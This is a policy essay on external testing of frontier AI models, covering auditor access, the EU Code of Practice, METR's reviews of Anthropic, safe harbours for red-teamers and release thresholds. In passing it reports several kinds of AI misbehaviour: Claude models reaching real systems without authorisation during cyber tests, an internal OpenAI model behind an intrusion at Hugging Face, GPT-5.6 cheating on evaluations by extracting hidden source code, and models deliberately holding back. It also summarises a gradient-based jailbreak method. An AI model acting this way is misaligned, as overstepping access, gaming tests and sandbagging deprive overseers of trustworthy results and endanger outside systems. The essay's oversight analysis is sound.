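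Company documents and staff can reveal problems that no attack on a model would find, such as a bad test result that managers left out of a report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the whole report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But when testers rely on documents and interviews, the company partly controls what they see.

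### Whether the public interface is enough

In early 2024 most outside tests of leading models used "black-box" access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need two further kinds of access. "White-box" access to weights, activations and gradients would let them mount stronger attacks, study how the model works and fine-tune it. Gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, so testers can use them to calculate attacks they would otherwise have to guess. "Outside-the-box" access to training methods, code, data and internal test results would let auditors look first where problems were most likely. The paper also called for auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without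 knowing it.

An earlier experiment supports their point about stronger attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of openly available models to calculate strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers had never seen. A red team that tries only hand-written prompts may therefore understate what an outsider can do, even without white-box access to the target.

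*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. They can use it on any kind of model, repeat their queries easily, and see how the system would behave in practice. It also avoids some of the risks of giving auditors more access. The paper does not settle when auditors need stronger access.

The right access depends on what the developer claims, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Testers can use the public interface to check a claim that safeguards would stop a malicious customer, but they need more access to check a claim that the model would be harmless without those safeguards. If the developer claims that the model doesn't deceive its overseers, good behaviour at the public interface is weak evidence, since a deceptive model would behave well there too.

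Testers with white-box access could see every activation in a large model and still fail to recognise a dangerous one, because researchers can so far interpret only a small part of what happens inside such models. Few outside teams have the staff and computing power to use this access well, so a law that granted it without paying for skilled people would achieve little.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

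Developers want to protect their weights and training methods. Testers also have secrets, such as classified questions about weapons, or test questions that would become useless if the developer trained a model on them. Testing on the developer's premises and machines protects the developer's secrets but may expose the testers' secrets.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give testers deep access without a copy of the weights. A developer can build an interface for requesting gradients or fine-tuning runs and do all the computing on its own machines. It can also let testers work in a secure room, as some governments do for researchers who study confidential records, and back this up with contracts and penalties for leaks.

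Specialised computer chips can keep the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs tests inside a sealed area of a processor, which even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions, both encrypted. The chip releases only the agreed result and a signed record of which software ran on which model. Anyone who later uses the model can check that it is the one the tester examined.

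This works best for a fixed set of questions. A human red-teamer needs to read each answer before deciding what to try next, so the answers can't stay sealed. Both sides have to inspect the software, because a program with a hidden flaw could leak the weights or produce a false score. The Code of Practice recommends similar hardware, "as appropriate", to protect unreleased weights while they are in use, so some developers may be able to adapt equipment they already have.

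Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could read material too sensitive to share and give auditors a summary or analysis of it. This could help auditors sort through millions of routine records. It is a poor choice for investigating whether AI models deceive people, unless the auditors can also check a random sample of the originals.

### What the EU's code gives evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes the skills and resources evaluation teams should have. It applies to a signatory's own teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to independent external evaluators.

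Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The Code suggests three ways to show this:

- a doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published test method that other experts have reviewed or many people use
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

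These are only indications, and "equivalent" experience leaves room for a gifted self-taught attacker.

The Code in effect accepts much of the argument for white-box access. The signatory must give the testing team adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, gradients, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list doesn't mention a copy of the weights. The team should also receive the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier test results.

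The team also needs a computing budget large enough for long, parallel and repeated tests. A model that would break into a network after ten hours looks harmless if the budget runs out after one. The Code also requires engineering support to fix the software bugs and needless refusals that would otherwise make a model look less capable than it is.

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the first decision about access with the developer, which must also consider whether deeper access would endanger the model's security. That concern is legitimate, but a developer could use it as an excuse. The Code would be stronger if it required developers to give evaluators written reasons for refusing any kind of access, and allowed the evaluators to publish the refusal.

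Appendix 3.5 adds that signatories may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Stored test questions could end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. The rule complicates the monitoring that developers normally do for misuse, because a red team's traffic looks like an attack. Evaluators who want to test whether that monitoring would catch them therefore have to permit the developer to analyse their traffic for that purpose.

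### What outside scrutiny has turned up

Developers can discover problems while preparing for an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had searched about 141,000 records of such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff identified those records in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. METR did not find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might have kept missing it if nobody outside had asked for the records.

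The same incidents show a danger in using outside testers. All four happened in tests that a single outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were running without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Any duty to contain dangerous tests should therefore cover outside testers as well as developers.

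METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks at OpenAI testing its internal system for detecting misaligned AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concern the company's reasoning more than its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's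 evidence alone.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that Anthropic's models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misalignment here means that the models might pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

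The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for outside access, although the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the company's own report.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But this time it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company could reasonably dislike that finding, so METR's agreement with the main conclusions seems sincere.

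### Who may publish, and who can end the arrangement

METR's terms at Anthropic changed during 2026. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, the team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

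Under the new terms, Anthropic may still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

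In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evidence about risk should be public while the science is this young. In ordinary auditing, a company makes a standard claim and an auditor confirms or rejects it. AI companies don't yet make such claims about losing control of a model, and there is no settled way to measure the risk. METR's experience supports Cotra's argument, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and neither METR nor Anthropic was sure how to combine it. Debate among many experts would be a much better way to interpret such evidence than one team's private judgement.

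Anthropic replies that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instructions for an attack should reach as few people as possible, but figures on computing power or the speed of research could at least go to a regulator and a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy rules, so that someone could challenge the first evaluator's interpretation.

A developer can also influence testers by threatening, even implicitly, to end their access. METR's pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 let a company withdraw without a public announcement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR relies on good relations with the companies it assesses. Brundage and colleagues note that such arrangements usually depend on individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers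 can substantially influence their timing and scope.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from judging Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

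Gyges is right that this comparison fails on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which a powerless or captive reviewer probably wouldn't do. A law could keep the benefits of such arrangements and remove much of the weakness by setting a minimum term, requiring a developer that ends an arrangement early to give a regulator its reasons, and letting the evaluator announce its departure.

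Payment raises a similar problem. A donor-funded non-profit can easily meet Anthropic's rule against financial dependence, but donations are unlikely to pay for yearly tests of every large developer, and donors may also have links to the industry. Apart from the common fund discussed earlier, insurers could commission the tests. An insurer that would have to pay after a theft or a disaster has a strong reason to want an accurate result. For now this is only a partial answer, because insurers have little experience of pricing such risks and may exclude the worst ones from their policies.

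### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

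The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

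Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But if employees don't know what they may say, the cautious ones will say nothing, and an evaluator with the right to interview them will learn little. Developers and evaluators could agree in writing on which subjects staff may discuss, through which channels, and who decides doubtful cases. Employees who followed those rules would then have a defence, and a company that disciplined someone could cite the rule they had broken.

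### Researchers who test without an invitation

Independent researchers often have no agreement with the developer. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a researcher looking for jailbreaks may lose their account or receive a legal threat. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen from its image generator after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

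*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to make two promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to close those researchers' accounts for such testing. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for people in advance. Researchers who lost access could appeal.

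*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, extended the idea to what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposed standard flaw reports with rules for testers, broad disclosure programmes that include legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

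Companies have adopted parts of this. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid for universal jailbreaks through special bounties. But OpenAI's bounty for biological risks accepted only approved applicants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such a programme finds flaws but doesn't protect researchers who want to choose their own subject and publish the results.

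A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, and only a statute could give researchers reliable protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The department wrote that policy for research on security flaws, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse or advice on poisons. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms.

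The main objection to protecting testers from legal action is that criminals would claim to be researchers when caught. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only testers who follow established good practice, and would avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue. Reasonable conditions might include reporting serious flaws promptly, keeping dangerous output private and never touching other customers' data. These conditions would exclude anyone who had already sold a jailbreak.

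### Accrediting testers

Accreditation would help developers and regulators recognise competent testers. California's planned register of AI auditors will show who may carry out audits, but it will be evidence of skill only if applicants have to demonstrate that skill to join. The Code's qualifications rely on degrees, publications and experience, which are better evidence that someone can design a good experiment than that they can break a safeguard. Some successful attackers in public jailbreak contests have none of these credentials.

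Penetration testers often qualify by breaking into a prepared network in a practical exam. An accrediting body could test red-teamers in a similar way, using a model with planted weaknesses. It would have to change the model regularly and test specialities separately, since an expert at manipulating chatbots may not know whether a recipe for a toxin would work. It could also withdraw accreditation from firms that repeatedly missed flaws others found soon afterwards.

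Strict accreditation would reduce the number of testers when there are already too few. It would also favour established firms, some of which might help write the accreditation exam. A legislature can limit the damage by requiring accreditation only for tests required by law. Anyone should be free to look for flaws in a public product and report them without accreditation.

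## How often to test, and at what points in a model's life

Even a skilled tester with full access can arrive too late to prevent harm. A law could require tests before training ends, before staff start using a model, before its public release, after a change to the model or its safeguards, after someone discovers a new kind of attack, or on fixed dates. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing at that point is convenient because the model is finished but not yet public, but the company may already have been using it internally for weeks.

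### Before training ends and before staff use the model

A thief can steal a model's weights before training ends. Developers save copies throughout the run, and the later copies may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A penetration test therefore has to come before the run, or at least before the model becomes worth stealing. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests a threshold for that, because its security rules exempt models less capable than the best open-weight model. A developer could forecast when its new model will pass that threshold and finish the penetration test by then.

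Testing an unfinished model gives the developer time to react. If the model shows a dangerous ability halfway through training, the developer can tighten security before the ability grows. Under the Code, signatories choose "trigger points" for such tests in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or computing, or when more people gain access. The tests can be light and automated, without outside evaluators, so a reassuring early result can't replace a later test.

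The next trigger for testing is the start of internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using their best models for AI research, engineering and producing training data. A misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research, insert flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the main cause of the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was an internal-only research model, so testing only finished public products could not have caught it.

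Developers have begun to test models before internal use, but only briefly. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the model's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) on 7 April. Charnock and colleagues report that the company allowed 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. That is long enough to run automated tests and read the worst results, but probably too short to design a new experiment if a result looks odd. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use. A company would still need separate tests of whether an employee could misuse the model or an intruder could copy it.

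The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. A signatory must also judge the risks acceptable before it uses a model, but it could apparently base that judgment on light tests and then use the model internally for months. Requiring the full assessment before wide internal use would close this gap but slow the company's own research.

### How long testers get before a release

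The Code gives evaluation teams time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Few disclosed testing periods are nearly that long. The figures in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that quotes system cards and testers' own reports. miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the entries.

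| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

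METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest to the testing time the Code suggests, at about 15 business days. The UK institute had Opus 4.6 for less than a sixth of the suggested time. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic later declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

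These periods don't show that anyone broke the Code. Twenty days is guidance, two of the six models were released before the Code existed, and a team with ready-made tests can do much of the preparation before it receives a model. Many developers never disclose how long testers had, so the sample may not be typical. But Apollo's refusal suggests that some testing periods are too short to answer the most important questions.

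Testers also need time to interpret their results. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so a tester who recorded the score without examining them could have badly misjudged the model's abilities.

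Longer testing may still be inconclusive if the developer restricts access. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. A law that sets a minimum testing period should also guarantee testers a minimum level of access throughout.

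### After a change or a new attack

Each new version needs its own test because newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts as an agent, including against prompt injection. Anthropic's other safeguards closed the gap in practice, but the company knew this only because it had retested both the model and the safeguards.

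A developer can also increase the risk without retraining a model, by connecting it to new tools, letting it compute for longer on each answer, or relaxing its refusals. In September OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests, according to The Next Web (2026). There are good reasons to do this, but testers who examine only the ordinary version will learn little about what someone could do with a password stolen from one of those teams.

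The Code requires signatories to complete a new full assessment before any change large enough to undermine their case for a model's safety reaches the market. This rule is sensible, but the developer decides which changes are large enough. A regulator could ask for a short automated test after every change and require the full assessment if the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

New attacks can make a good test result obsolete even if the model stays the same. In June, a jailbreak involving cybersecurity led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The public regained access on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Since a jailbreak for one model often works on others, every large developer should respond to a discovery like this by trying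 the same attack on its own models.

The Code partly does this. Signatories must reopen an assessment if they have reason to think it no longer holds. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and major improvements in testing methods. But signatories need only finish the reassessment within "a reasonable amount of time". A full reassessment may well take weeks, but trying one known attack on an existing model takes far less time, so a law could require that part within a few days.

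### Fixed dates, and Anthropic's releases in 2026

Charnock and colleagues point out that a fixed reporting schedule is easier to enforce and verify, while reports triggered by significant changes may be more informative but rely on developers to monitor themselves. They propose that companies report on their internal models after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They admit that "significant change" still needs a definition, and that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports. Although they propose this rule for reports, it could also apply to tests.

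A fixed schedule suits penetration tests of a company's network, because staff, software and permissions change a little every week and no release can serve as a trigger. Legislators have chosen intervals ranging from six months, for the audits in the federal proposals, to three years, for tests of banks. Three years is much too long for AI developers because they rebuild their systems so often.

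Fixed test dates work badly on their own for models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, gave selected partners Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June. The table shows how many days each model would have been available before its first compulsory test if a law had required tests of every model in use on 1 January each year, or on both 1 January and 1 July.

| Model | Yearly test | Half-yearly test | Test before each release |
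|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 330 | 146 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 269 | 85 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 206 | 22 | 0 |

If testers examined only the newest model on each date, the half-yearly test would have covered only Fable 5, and the yearly test would have covered none of the three models, because Anthropic has released newer ones since. When releases fall at random between tests, the average wait is half the interval, or about 91 days for a half-yearly test. The average wait for these three models was 84 days.

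A test before each release covers all three, but only from the day the model leaves the company. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days before that point. The law would also have to define a release, because some models reach a limited group first or never go further. Mythos Preview went only to partners, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group before releasing it to the public on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. The clearest trigger would be the first access by anyone outside the company.

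Testing every release thoroughly could take up much of the time between releases. About 43 working days separated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a 20-day test would have taken nearly half that time. Anthropic also released other models during the year, including Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1. A workable law would probably require a long outside test only for models with new abilities or weaker safeguards, and a shorter one for the rest.

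Fixed dates are still useful as a backstop. Under the Code, signatories update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed. That exemption is too generous, because attackers may have improved in the meantime. The tests also need regular replacement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

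Outside testers can respond to events faster if they already have a contract. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If those contracts allow for work at short notice, the auditors could test a model soon after a new jailbreak or a sudden jump in ability, instead of waiting for the next annual visit.

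### Continuous testing by AI agents

Automated attackers could remove most of the waiting by testing a model continuously. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It promised to keep automated red-teaming running while the model was in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that people reported. At a rental price of $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the search would have cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million. A large developer can easily afford that, but most outside testers can't. Smaller searches can be much cheaper. FAR.AI's toolkit broke Grok 4.5 for $58.

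Automated tools have found serious flaws, including the universal jailbreaks that the UK institute's technique generated against the best-defended systems. They are also good at checking whether earlier fixes still work. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and a program can repeat this check after every update at little cost.

It is harder to measure what automated attackers miss. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch despite OpenAI's huge automated search, though OpenAI may have done some of that searching afterwards. A crowd of people also beat the automated search in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues. An automated attacker also can't show how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, or whether an intruder can get into the server room. People still have to separate the real findings from the false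 alarms.

OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack its research systems. A model from the same company may share the blind spots of the model or code it is attacking. If both learned from similar data, the attacker may not try the attacks that the target has never learned to resist. A related model that grades the answers may miss the same harmful ones. An attacker trained on past jailbreaks will tend to look for similar ones. These are reasons for caution, not measured effects. If two testers each miss 20 per cent of flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second tester will find nothing new and together they will still miss 20 per cent.

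A model might also hold back on purpose, as Astra could when OpenAI told it to, so a developer can't assume that a model reporting no flaws has really looked for them.

Using another company's model as the attacker would reduce the weaknesses that attacker and target share, although models trained on similar internet text may still have some in common. People who work differently from any model are a better check. Anthropic ran a one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection alongside its other tests of Opus 4.8. Developers could count the flaws that only outsiders found. If that number stayed high while the company's own agents reported nothing, a regulator would know that the agents' failure to find flaws was weak evidence of security.

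## What test findings should change: release decisions, repairs and reports to regulators

Testing reduces risk only if someone acts on the results. After a serious finding, a developer can repair the weakness and test again, or add safeguards around it, such as a filter or closer monitoring. It can also give fewer people access to the model, delay or cancel the release, or go ahead with the release and state the risk publicly.

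How a developer should respond depends partly on what the testers found. If one customer can read another's files, the developer has an ordinary software flaw and can usually fix it within days. If the model can break into well-protected systems, the danger comes from the model's skill, so the developer has to rely on safeguards, restrict access or delay release. Since a developer can't recall published weights, a serious finding should stop their publication more readily than the launch of a hosted service.

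### Fixed thresholds and argued judgements

A developer can decide in advance which result will stop a release. It might promise not to release a model if experts find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in under 40 hours. Finding one in 30 hours would then stop the release, whatever the managers think. Alternatively, the developer can look at all the evidence and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could then release the model despite the 30-hour jailbreak because it uses monitoring to find and close most accounts that use the jailbreak.

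A fixed threshold is easier to enforce and harder to dismiss when a launch date is near. But nobody knows how many expert hours correspond to an acceptable risk, and a model that resists attack for 41 hours is hardly safer than one that resists for 39. The tests behind a threshold also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws.

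An argued judgement can take such problems into account, but the people who make it usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Stelling and colleagues recommend linked thresholds, under which a model that reaches a stated level of danger must have safeguards of a stated strength. If the developer can't achieve that strength, it pauses. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of the companies' frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

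The two approaches work best together. A fixed threshold can block the release by default, and the developer can lift the block only with a written argument that someone outside the company reads.

### Deciding and reporting under the EU's code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines them in a similar way. Under Commitment 4, signatories set out in their framework how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks the Code lists, they must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. They must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability and attackers may get round its safeguards.

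A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. If they aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again.

Commitment 7 lets the AI Office check that grading. The company must send the Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks. For each relevant test, it must also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't pick the ones that make its model look safest. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

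The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, and the Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The Office may not read about a serious finding until customers have the model, which is too late if they have downloaded its weights. The Code would be stronger if developers had to deliver the report some weeks before publishing weights.

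### The rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

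The thresholds leave room for interpretation. A model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and OpenAI decides what counts as "many". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU and Californian rules, describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. But it also reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This practice is valuable because an inconclusive test then leads to more caution.

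Google DeepMind has a similar system of "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, since updated). An internal body must approve a documented safety case before the company can release a model broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

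Anthropic used to make the firmest promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

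The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. It has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. By then, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times in under five months. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises were worthless.

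Anthropic's argument has some merit. A careful company that stops alone loses customers and influence, and a competitor may create the danger anyway. OpenAI reserves a similar option in its framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. But if every company measures its safeguards against its competitors', one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues give the same warning about frameworks that define risk relative to other developers.

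This is really an argument for a common rule, since a pause that the law imposes on every developer doesn't put careful ones at a disadvantage. The Code, which all three companies have signed, already goes some way towards such a rule. It forbids signatories from proceeding with an unacceptable risk even when their competitors are less careful, though signatories could still define "acceptable" loosely.

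### When findings changed a release

Astra is the clearest public case of test results delaying a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Further tests confirmed the result. Among other things, Astra built a complete attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web page. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

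OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the test results and the July incident at Hugging Face. The incident had already led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors.

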